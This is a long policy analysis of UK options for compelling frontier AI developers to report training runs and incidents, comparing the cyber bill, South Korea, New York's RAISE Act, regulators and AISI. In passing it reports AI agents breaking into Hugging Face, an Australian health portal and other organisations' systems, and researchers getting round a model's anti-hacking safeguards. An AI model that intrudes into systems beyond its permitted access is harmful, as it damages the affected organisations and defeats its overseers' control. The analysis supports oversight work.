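The cyber bill regulates providers of certain digital services, such as search engines, and peers first tried to add AI companies by name. Kidron and Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of those services (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). The probing amendment was meant to make the minister explain whether the definition already covered models and agents. If adopted, it would have required AI companies above the bill's size threshold to tell their regulator about a significant incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. The Act itself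 would have set out this reporting duty, although it would have covered incidents and not training runs.

Ministers preferred a clause of their own. On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill because AI was advancing so fast. He mentioned finding and reporting near misses, reducing AI risks that span several organisations, and investigating incidents properly so that others could learn from them. He promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. The government tabled the clause a week later and left consultation with industry until afterwards. According to Telecompaper, the clause was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring.

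The clause on AI agents got less expert scrutiny than the rest of the bill. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *7th Report* (2026), which covers the bill, came out on 21 July, when peers could still act on its advice. An amendment paper on the UK Parliament website includes a change that responds to one of its recommendations. But the report appeared a month before the vendor amendments and three months before the clause on AI agents. The Lords were due to debate the clause on 26 October, so the committee would have had only a week to produce a further report in time to advise them.

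Smith, writing two days before that debate, expected it to be the only real chance for either House to examine the clause, but MPs debated the bill again on 24 November, after the Lords had added the clause. The second debate did little to clarify it. According to Miller, the Labour MP Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, and he said he might have to write to her. Ministers reasonably say they need flexible powers because they cannot predict every future case, but they should be able to describe one present case. The obvious example was the break-in at Hugging Face, though it may not have qualified, since Hugging Face is not an essential service in Britain.

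Whether the clause applies to AI developers depends partly on the rest of the bill. Smith argued that an AI model's developer could come within the bill as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used the model. According to the department's first memorandum, published by UK Parliament, a critical supplier must supply goods or services to a provider of essential or digital services and rely on network and information systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must also be capable of causing disruption with a significant impact on the economy or daily life.

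A developer could meet this test if a power company relied on a model running on the developer's computers to keep the electricity flowing, because a failure of those computers could interrupt the supply. Smith's argument is much weaker for open-weight models. A power company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines doesn't depend on the developer's systems, so an incident there wouldn't interrupt the supply. The developer of a widely downloaded Chinese model would therefore be harder to bring within the test than an American company selling access over the internet.

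Smith was right that the bill could reach companies abroad, but it could do so from the start, before the October clause. It allowed regulations to impose duties on people "whether or not established in the UK" if they carry on an essential activity there or supply something that such an activity depends on. This link to an essential activity in the UK is an important limit. A Californian laboratory with no customers carrying on such activities would be outside the regulations, however large its models were.

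Smith's broad account of the clause and Miller's narrower one can probably both be true, since an official investigating a "loss of oversight or control" would want to inspect and test the agent. Miller objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. A court might read the clause less literally, and the words "or control" should cover many companies that never watched their agents. But the clause would still apply only after an incident, so officials could use it to ask why an agent had misbehaved but not to find out that a developer was about to train a much more capable one.

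Ministers might be able to use the bill's wider powers to require reports of training runs. They could begin by naming a new "essential activity". The minister must consider the activity essential to the economy or to daily life, and supplying AI models might qualify if enough businesses came to rely on a handful of them. Both Houses would have to approve the regulations. Further regulations could then require developers to keep records and report on the security of their systems. The maximum fine could not exceed £17 million or 10% of turnover, whichever was higher, and companies could appeal against penalties.

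The scheme would probably fail at the last step, because the regulations have to concern the security or resilience of systems that an essential activity uses or relies on. If a developer reports that it will train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, officials learn very little about whether the computers serving its existing customers are secure. Ministers could perhaps demand details of a training cluster that shared a network with those computers, but a general duty to report training runs would need a new clause or a new Act.

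The bill's powers are wide, but Parliament limited them to a defined subject and capped the fines, so members can predict roughly how a future minister could use them. The same approach would work for AI. An Act could let ministers change the threshold, the counting rules and the timing of reports, while fixing the purpose of the duty and the maximum penalty.

Peers who asked for an AI duty in the cyber bill got a power to investigate incidents instead. That power was not yet in force on 1 December, because the bill had not become law.

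### South Korea's presidential decree

South Korea already leaves the compute threshold to the government. Its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have arrangements for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must also report the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Article 32 does not require them to announce training runs in advance.

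A presidential decree is similar to British regulations but involves parliament even less. The cabinet considers the draft and the president signs it without a vote in the National Assembly. Assembly committees can review the decree afterwards and object that it departs from the Act, but the Assembly would have to pass a new law to overturn it.

The decree set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and also required that the system use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. These added conditions seem to go beyond the relevant provision of the Act, which mentions only compute, and they let officials decide that a model above the threshold is not covered. When the law took effect, officials said they knew of no Korean model that met the whole test. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the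 maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly £15,000.

Supporters of delegation can fairly point out that the compute threshold was ready when the Act came into force, thirteen months after the Assembly passed it, and that the Assembly did not have to debate the figure. But the Act gave the government much less discretion than British ministers usually ask for. It specified compute as the measure, the companies' duties, the minister who receives the reports and the maximum fine. The main thing left to the decree was the threshold, and the government set it at a level where the duty applied to hardly anyone.

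That number would be easy to change. A Korean ministry normally publishes a draft decree for at least 40 days of public comment, and then needs only the approval of the cabinet and the president. A government could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ within a few months, or effectively end the duty just as quickly by raising it to 10³⁰.

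## The case for giving the power to a regulator

A minister who can lower the compute threshold within months could raise it just as quickly to a level that no model reaches. Some people would therefore give the power to a regulator, a public body with its own board and staff that can make binding rules and penalise those who break them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and investment firms, works this way. Parliament would create the duty to report or register, and the regulator would set the threshold, decide how to count compute and keep the register.

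A regulator's officials would read the notices and learn things a minister would not. Suppose the models reported this year at 10²⁶ FLOP do as well in tests as last year's did at 4 × 10²⁶. A model as capable as last year's smallest reported ones might now need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and nobody would have to report it. A regulator could see this and lower the reporting threshold itself. AISI's record suggests that the state can hire people able to make that judgement. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, against $10 million for its American equivalent, and many of its technical staff took a pay cut to join.

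But a minister can take advice from a regulator's experts. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom, the communications regulator, advised on which websites should carry the heaviest duties, and the Secretary of State set the thresholds in regulations in 2025. Ofcom has to keep the register of sites that meet them. Expertise alone is therefore a reason to require ministers to consult experts, but it is not enough to justify letting the experts decide.

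Continuity is a better reason to give the power to a regulator. Responsibility for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill moved between departments within a year, even though the same party stayed in government. Members of a regulator's board usually serve fixed terms that run past elections, and the staff who set a threshold would probably still be there to revise it.

A regulator would also be further removed from lobbying. The minister who sets a reporting threshold may also be trying to persuade the same companies to build data centres in Britain. The government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997 for a similar reason, because ministers had been tempted to cut them before elections. The Chancellor still sets the inflation target, and the Bank chooses the rate that should meet it. The comparison is less helpful for judging results, because the Bank can check its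 work against a monthly inflation figure and there is no published figure for the dangerous models that a reporting threshold has missed. Companies can lobby regulators too, and a small AI regulator would recruit from the companies it supervised and lose staff to them.

Regulators can also change rules quickly. The FCA normally has to consult first, but it can skip this step if the delay would harm consumers, and its rules need no vote in Parliament.

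### The Commons committee's three-way split

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee supported a regulator in its November 2026 report, though one with a narrower job. It identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Ministers have not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable. Nobody has a statutory power to access models, have developers' safety claims independently checked, or restrict or halt a model's deployment. Developers do not have to report incidents or produce evidence of safety before release, and the controls on training and on a company's own use of unreleased models are too weak. The committee also found weak safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models, along with poor routes to compensation and too little protection for whistleblowers.

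The list does not include the lack of a register or of advance notice of training runs, but the committee's remedies would need something of the kind, because a regulator must know about a training run to pause it. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill to create a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services.

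Under the committee's split, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. It is unclear who would set a compute threshold. If ministers decided that the government must know about any model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, converting that into a number of FLOP would be technical work, but exempting universities or start-ups would be a political choice. The committee's emphasis on ministers suggests that they would at least approve the number, so its report supports having a regulator keep the register more strongly than having one decide who must be on it.

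Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further two months earlier. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, its chair, Alex Sobel, who also introduced the superintelligence bill, called for a single AI regulator "to set policy, monitor performance" and enforce the rules. That regulator would oversee AI in every sector. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that one body might lack the specialist knowledge to understand how hospitals and law firms use AI, and might treat them alike.

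This objection is much weaker against a regulator that deals only with the training of large models, since a training run does not belong to any sector. The blogger oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that such a regulator could even reduce the total burden of regulation, because it would deal with problems in a model's design once.

The government has not accepted either plan. In April 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated where people use them, and that AISI's role was to build evidence on the risks (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Departments normally answer a select committee within two months, so a reply to the business committee is due by about 18 January 2027. No reply had appeared by early December.

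Burnham commented on the subject twelve days after the report came out, when he read MPs a letter in which AISI warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (Lynch and Corbett, *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and said he wanted independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. He presented this as an aim for international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and did not promise a British regulator.

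The committee asked for its bill in the next parliamentary session, which may not begin until late 2027. On that timetable a new regulator could hardly open before 2028.

### Lord Holmes's bill

The best-known British attempt to set up an AI regulator by law is Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. He introduced it in November 2023, and the Lords passed it in May 2024, shortly before it lapsed at the general election. He reintroduced it in 2025, but it did not become law.

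The text reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2024* (2023) would do little to reassure people who distrust ministerial powers. Clause 1 leaves the creation of the AI Authority to the Secretary of State, who "must by regulations make provision to create" it but has no deadline. The clause lists the Authority's functions but does not specify who sits on its board, who appoints them or who pays for it. Both Houses would have to approve the regulations in draft, so MPs who wanted a more independent board could only reject the whole plan.

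The Secretary of State could later change the Authority's functions, or dissolve it, by further regulations. The minister would have to consult, but only people the minister considered appropriate, and both Houses would then vote. A board that set an unpopular threshold would know that the government could abolish the Authority after a short debate. Parliament created Ofcom through a dedicated Act in 2002, which gives it much more protection.

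The bill gives the Authority no power to make rules, so it would not set thresholds. The Authority would look for gaps in regulation, coordinate existing regulators, monitor risks and accredit independent auditors. The bill itself would amend the Companies Act 2006 to require company reports to cover any development, deployment or use of AI. Its other main duties on businesses depend on regulations made by the minister.

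Clause 5 contains a different kind of reporting duty. The minister must make regulations requiring "any person involved in training AI" to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property used, and to confirm that its owners consented. Officials would learn which books and images had gone into a model, but not how large it was, when training started or what safety tests the developer planned. The clause has no compute threshold, so as written it covers a doctoral student training a small model on a laptop as well as OpenAI, though the regulations could set different rules for different cases.

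Clause 8 lets regulations create offences and impose fines but sets no maximum penalty for either. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee expects an Act to state the maximum penalty. Regulations that contained a penalty would need a vote in both Houses, while those without one would go through the negative procedure. The minister could therefore introduce the duty to supply training records without a vote by attaching no penalty to it.

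Most of these faults are easy to repair. An Act could set up the Authority directly, fix its functions and the terms of its board, and let it choose a compute threshold within a stated range. Regulations would only need to set the opening date. Parliament could also give the job to an existing regulator, as it did with Ofcom and online safety. However, the Tony Blair Institute warned in its 2024 paper that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical knowledge to deal with AI.

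Peers continued to argue for the bill's ideas after it lapsed. In a debate on 4 June 2026, one speaker called for AI principles to be put into statute and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### New York's oversight office

New York has already created a specialist office by statute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. That version required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and to make unredacted safety plans available to the state's homeland security division and Attorney General, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad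 obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the annual audit. They also brought the act closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

The final Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its heavier duties only on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* sets out what each group must do:

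| Duty | Who must comply | When |
|---|---|---|
| Register and file a disclosure statement | Large developers | By 1 January 2027 |
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers | Review at least once a year |
| Submit summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large developers | Quarterly, under current guidance |
| Publish a report on a new or substantially changed model | All covered developers | At or before release |
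| Report a critical safety incident | All covered developers | Within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases |

The register lists companies, not models, so it mainly gives officials a named contact at each company and legal leverage over it. The Act also does not require advance notice of training runs. This is a little surprising, because the drafters had already identified who could give it. The Act's definition of a developer includes anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations.

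The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the scheme within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. It can make rules and, Davis Polk notes, approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, which would spare companies from reporting the same incident twice. The legislature kept the 10²⁶ threshold and the revenue test in the statute and left the office to work out much of the detail, such as the quarterly deadline.

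New York's experience also shows that an expert body can be slow to hire its experts. DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), nine months after Hochul signed the Act and just over three months before it was due to take effect. Work then moved faster. The office opened its registration portal in November, and on 17 November the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). A new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will help the office review companies' safety frameworks.

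The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state could also act against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson would not explain how. Companies have until 1 January to register, so nobody yet knows whether the office can make a reluctant company comply.

### Who checks the regulator

In Britain, Parliament usually scrutinises a regulator's rules less than a minister's regulations. FCA rules are not statutory instruments. Neither House votes on them, and the committees that examine regulations do not see them. Lords committees complained about "disguised" legislation in 2021, and they would have good reason to complain about an AI regulator with the same powers. If that regulator lowered the reporting threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, an MP who thought this unfair to universities could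 write to its chief executive or raise it in a debate, but could not force a vote to stop the change.

Supporters of regulators reply that Parliament rarely rejects regulations, and that an open consultation run by experts may test a threshold better than a 90-minute debate. The FCA must normally publish a draft rule with an estimate of its costs and benefits, and explain how it has dealt with the responses. Parliament also monitors regulators. Since 2023 the FCA has had to notify parliamentary committees when it consults on new rules, and the Lords set up a committee on financial regulation in 2024.

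The case for giving the power to a regulator is good where breaking a rule leads to a civil penalty, but weaker where it is a crime. Breaking a Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rule is not in itself an offence, so the FCA can rewrite its rules without changing what counts as a crime. If executives could be imprisoned for failing to report a training run, a regulator that lowered the reporting threshold would be extending the criminal law without a vote by elected politicians.

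Ofcom's codes of practice offer a compromise. Ofcom drafts them, the Secretary of State lays them before Parliament, and either House can reject them within 40 days. An AI Act could handle the threshold the same way and require the minister to lay the regulator's figure unchanged. Either House could still reject the figure, but ministers could no longer adjust it after hearing from the companies.

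### Whether AISI should be the regulator

AISI already has the specialists, which is a reason to give it the power. But if it finds a dangerous flaw in a model, it can tell the developer and ministers but cannot order anyone to fix it. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded in July 2026 that AISI had built world-class technical skill but remained disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that can compel access to models and set conditions for their release.

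The main argument against turning AISI into that regulator is that companies let it test unreleased models partly because it cannot punish them. If its staff could use what they found to fine a company or block a release, the company's lawyers would probably advise it to hand over only what the law required. Aviation has separate bodies because pilots and engineers speak more freely to investigators who cannot take away their licences. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash and does not assign blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority enforces the rules.

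Enforcement would also change the work of AISI's staff. Researchers who accepted lower pay to test new models might leave if they had to check registration forms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the technical staff AISI's "most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. They would instead widen AISI's remit to include helping to set standards for private testing firms, which the national accreditation service could then certify.

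Voluntary access has already failed once. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to AISI. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI's access returned after 17 days. When Narayan announced new tests in October, he said that a country reliant on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

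The episode is weak evidence for either side. Having no power to punish anyone did not stop AISI from losing access. But an American official told Politico that reviewing new models first was American policy, and a British statute would not have changed that. Companies facing a White House request that conflicted with a British legal duty might have delayed their British release.

Keeping AISI and the regulator separate, as the business committee proposes, would avoid most of the damage to cooperation, but it would leave the difficult question of what AISI may pass on. Companies would treat the two as one body if AISI had to give the regulator everything it found, but if AISI could pass on nothing, the regulator might approve a model that AISI knew was dangerous. An Act could allow AISI to disclose information only where it believed there was a risk of serious harm, and leave the regulator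 to demand the rest directly from the developer.

A regulator would also compete with AISI for scarce staff, though how much depends on its powers. It would need specialists like AISI's to decide whether to pause a training run, but not to receive notices and keep a register. American officials expected their 2024 proposal to cover no more than fifteen companies. A small team could handle a British register of that size, with AISI advising on the threshold.

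## The case against compulsion by one country

A British reporting duty would fall mainly on companies based in California and China, whoever sets the threshold. Ministers give this as their main reason for not legislating. They think Britain has little leverage over these companies, depends on their models, and could lose access to the models if it made legal demands.

On 6 December 2026, a BBC interviewer asked Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, whether the law could force AI developers to allow independent testing, which Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had urged the day before. According to Nation.Cymru, Reynolds answered that no one country could pass a law for the most advanced work, because it happens in the United States and reaches China some time later. He said a legal step would be counterproductive if Britain "lost access to the frontier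 models" as a result, and that having rules but "no one to regulate" was as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

Access matters to the government for safety as well as for business. In September Reynolds said that Britain must see what other countries are developing to be sure of "regulating in the right way", according to LBC's *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models*. AISI learns far more by testing a model than it could from a form giving the model's size, so a duty to file the form would do more harm than good if it led to AISI losing access to the model.

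"No one to regulate" is an exaggeration, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. The argument is also in tension with itself, since a company beyond the reach of British law would have no reason to keep its models out of Britain to escape it. The danger Reynolds describes exists only if the law can affect developers, and it then depends on how much a developer would give up to avoid filing a report.

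Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has been less consistent. In August he said that binding rules were possible if voluntary arrangements failed, and he also told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every leading Western model, as IBTimes UK reported. At Labour's autumn conference he declined to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought the copyright claim overstated English law. Copyright owners may sue a developer who trains on their material without a licence, but that does not amount to a ban on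 developing the model.

British copyright law would not help with models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the model was trained in Britain.

By 12 October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". He also made one of the better arguments against his colleague's position, saying in the speech ITPro reported that if the British state cannot control the technologies the country depends on, "neither can the people that it represents".

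### The international alternative

Andy Burnham wants to respond with an agreement between governments, reached through Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Leaders would sign this "Manchester Compact" at a summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Before that, AISI will publish proposed technical standards for discussion. Burnham's four "guardrails" include openness about risks and quick reports of incidents, but the text from 10 Downing Street does not mention notice of training runs or a register of models.

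An agreement that included Washington would solve the problem Reynolds describes, since American law clearly applies to American developers. But President Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, backed a Finnish call for mandatory testing before release, but the United States and China did not, and Britain had not signed by late September. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, urged Burnham to sign and then broker terms with Washington, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

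If the Manchester Compact is a binding treaty that requires developers to report, ministers will probably still need an Act to make companies in Britain comply, because a treaty does not change the law in Britain until Parliament passes legislation to carry it out. If the compact is only a declaration, companies will be as free not to report as they are now. A bill introduced just after the summit that moved at the pace of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would not become law before the end of 2028.

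### Have companies withheld models because of regulation?

The best evidence on this comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. Researchers there compared the American release dates of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 with the dates in the EU and Britain. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

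| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld, compared with the US | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days, for one web app | none |

The top-ranked model was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Even then, European software developers could build on it from the same day as Americans, and only the consumer website reached Europe later.

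The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. They attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The 68 cases probably count a model twice if its developer held it back from both markets, since 11 per cent of 375 releases is about 41 and seven per cent is about 26, which together roughly match the total.

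So regulation does sometimes delay models, and the government is right to take that into account. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, also asks policymakers to consider delays when they design AI rules (Markeviciute 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). But the main cause of the delays was data protection law, particularly its limits on training with personal data. A company that breaches those limits may have to change how it builds its product, whereas it can report a training run without changing the product.

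The study offers little direct evidence about reporting duties. The European duty to notify the Commission of the largest models took effect in August 2025, so the study covers its first ten months. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model reached Europe or Britain late. However, the Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026, after the data ended, so companies had less to fear from it than they do now.

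The attributions also depend partly on companies' public statements, and a company that dislikes a law has an interest in blaming it. Many European policymakers suspect that American companies delay products to make a political point, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. If they are right, the burden of complying is a poor guide to the risk that a company will withhold a model, because it might do so over a trivial duty to discourage other governments from copying the law. That would support Reynolds's case, but the same argument would then apply to any AI law in any country.

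Smith cites GovAI's 7% figure against the government's clause on AI agents. To show why delays matter, Smith points to a security flaw that someone using OpenAI's tools found in October in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate runs 70% of websites. A country that gets such tools late may also find such flaws late. The harm from a delay therefore depends on which model is delayed, but minor updates and major advances count equally in the 7% figure.

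### When Washington withheld the models

GovAI's researchers suggested that American security policy might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Events in 2026 support this view. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

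In September, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and the White House asked for the first look at new models. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the White House request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. The block did not cover every new model that autumn, since AISI had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, reports that the White House relented in October after Narayan lobbied it.

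This gives Reynolds some support. Access came back because a British minister asked for it, and he might have been received less warmly if Britain had been threatening to fine the companies concerned.

But Britain had no AI law when it lost access, so holding back from legislation had not protected it. A reporting duty might even be more useful when AISI cannot get a model to test, because the developer could still tell it that the model existed, how large the training run was and which tests the company had done. An American order might forbid that too, and a British Act would have to deal with the conflict. It could excuse a developer whose own government prohibits it from answering, as long as the developer tells British officials that this is the reason.

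### Binding a company abroad

Parliament can make rules for companies anywhere in the world if it does so clearly, and it usually limits them to companies with some connection to Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore overstates the legal obstacle when it describes most leading developers as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach".

The most useful connection between a foreign developer and Britain is its customers there. The Online Safety Act covers an internet service based anywhere if it has a significant number of British users or treats Britain as a target market. An AI Act could adapt this test to catch models before they go on sale, by requiring any company that already supplies an AI service in Britain to report its next large training run, wherever it takes place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all be covered today.

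Having a subsidiary in Britain does not always bring a foreign company within reach of British disclosure powers. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided that the Serious Fraud Office could not compel KBR, an American engineering company, to hand over documents it held abroad, although KBR had British subsidiaries. KBR itself did no business in Britain, and the Act in question did not clearly extend to foreign companies. The Court of Appeal later let the competition authority demand documents from the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen under a differently worded Act. A drafter who wants reports from a Californian parent should therefore expressly cover parent companies in the Act, rather than rely on a duty placed on the London subsidiary.

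Data centres are the simplest case because the machines and their operators are in Britain, but few of the largest training runs happen there.

A British regulator could fine an American developer but would find it harder to collect the money. American courts do not ordinarily enforce another country's fines, and California's statute on foreign judgments excludes them, so the regulator would have to find money, property or people in Britain. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information, which is very similar to failing to file an AI report. 4chan has no British office. Its lawyers had already said that it would not pay such fines, and it had sued Ofcom in an American court.

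Even when a company engages with the regulator, a case can take years. Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, finding that British law did not cover the company's activities. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back. By then the two sides had spent more than three years disputing whether the regulator had the power to impose the fine.

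The law would be easier to enforce against the largest AI developers than against 4chan. They have British staff, leases, bank accounts and contracts, including some with the government. A company that wants to sell to banks and hospitals also can't easily break the law openly. An Act could make senior managers personally liable too, which would matter to those who live in London or expect to visit.

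If a developer has no assets in Britain, the sanction that works is to cut off its service. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies, advertisers or internet providers to stop dealing with an offending site. The AI equivalent would be an order forbidding British businesses to use the developer's models. But this would cause Britain the loss that Reynolds wants to avoid. No minister would want to take a model away from hospitals because its developer had filed a form late, and the developer would know that, so the threat is credible only against a company whose models Britain can do without.

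Britain may be unable to cut off access to open-weight models from a developer with no British business, because anyone could already have copied the files. Plans for regulation by the United States have a similar gap. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body to review leading models from any country before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he did not explain how it would compel Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to take part.

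### Disclosure on the companies' terms

Supporters of a duty reply that under the voluntary system, governments learn only what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. According to Mondaq, Anthropic said this prompted it to review its past security tests, and it found that its models had got into the systems of three organisations. Meta reported a case of its own on 6 August, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Anthropic deserves credit for looking, but it might not have looked if OpenAI had not disclosed the break-in.

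An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data portal in June, but officials made the breach public only in late September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A legal reporting deadline would have helped only if OpenAI had noticed the breach. Neal Swaelens, who runs the firm Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting will have little effect unless companies also monitor their agents as they run.

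These cases support a duty to report incidents more than a duty to report training runs. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gives an example closer to training runs. It reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. A training report would contain that sort of fact, and the British public learned it because Amodei chose to disclose it.

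The other main reply is that reporting would burden a developer less than leaving Britain. A report on a training run takes some staff time, while withdrawing would mean losing every British customer, so no company would withdraw over the paperwork alone. A developer might still fear that its report would leak, or that officials would ask for the model next, unless the Act itself limits what they can demand and disclose.

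The companies don't oppose compulsion in principle. Under Hassabis's plan, review would start as voluntary and could become a condition of selling in the American market. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan, and Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block unsafe models. But they were all talking about rules made by the US government, which had just shown it could switch off a model within hours. Their support doesn't mean they would accept rules made by the UK.

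Labour once thought that Britain could make such rules. In February 2024, while in opposition, it said it would require companies to tell the government when they planned to develop AI systems above a certain level of capability, as Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* reported. This was in effect a duty to report training runs. Most of the developers were foreign then too, so their location cannot by itself explain why the party changed its mind. A less cooperative American government probably explains more of it.

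Metreweli's speech in Doha offers some support to both sides. She asked developers to let independent testers examine advanced models, including open-weight ones, before release, and said that their commitment to human supervision "needs to be made concrete", according to LBC's *MI6 tracking 'potentially catastrophic risks' linked to AI*. She did not ask for a law. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that she expected regulation to lag behind the technology, did not want people "to wait to be compelled", and said that no nation could make AI safe alone. Reynolds could agree with nearly all of what she said.

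### Europe and Australia as tests

The EU already provides a test of whether developers withdraw from places that compel them to report. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore its notification duty and the other rules for general-purpose models. GovAI's comparison could be repeated for releases after that date, with Britain as the control because it has no such duty. If new models began to reach the EU weeks after they reached Britain, and companies blamed the AI Act more than data protection, Reynolds would have much better evidence than he has now.

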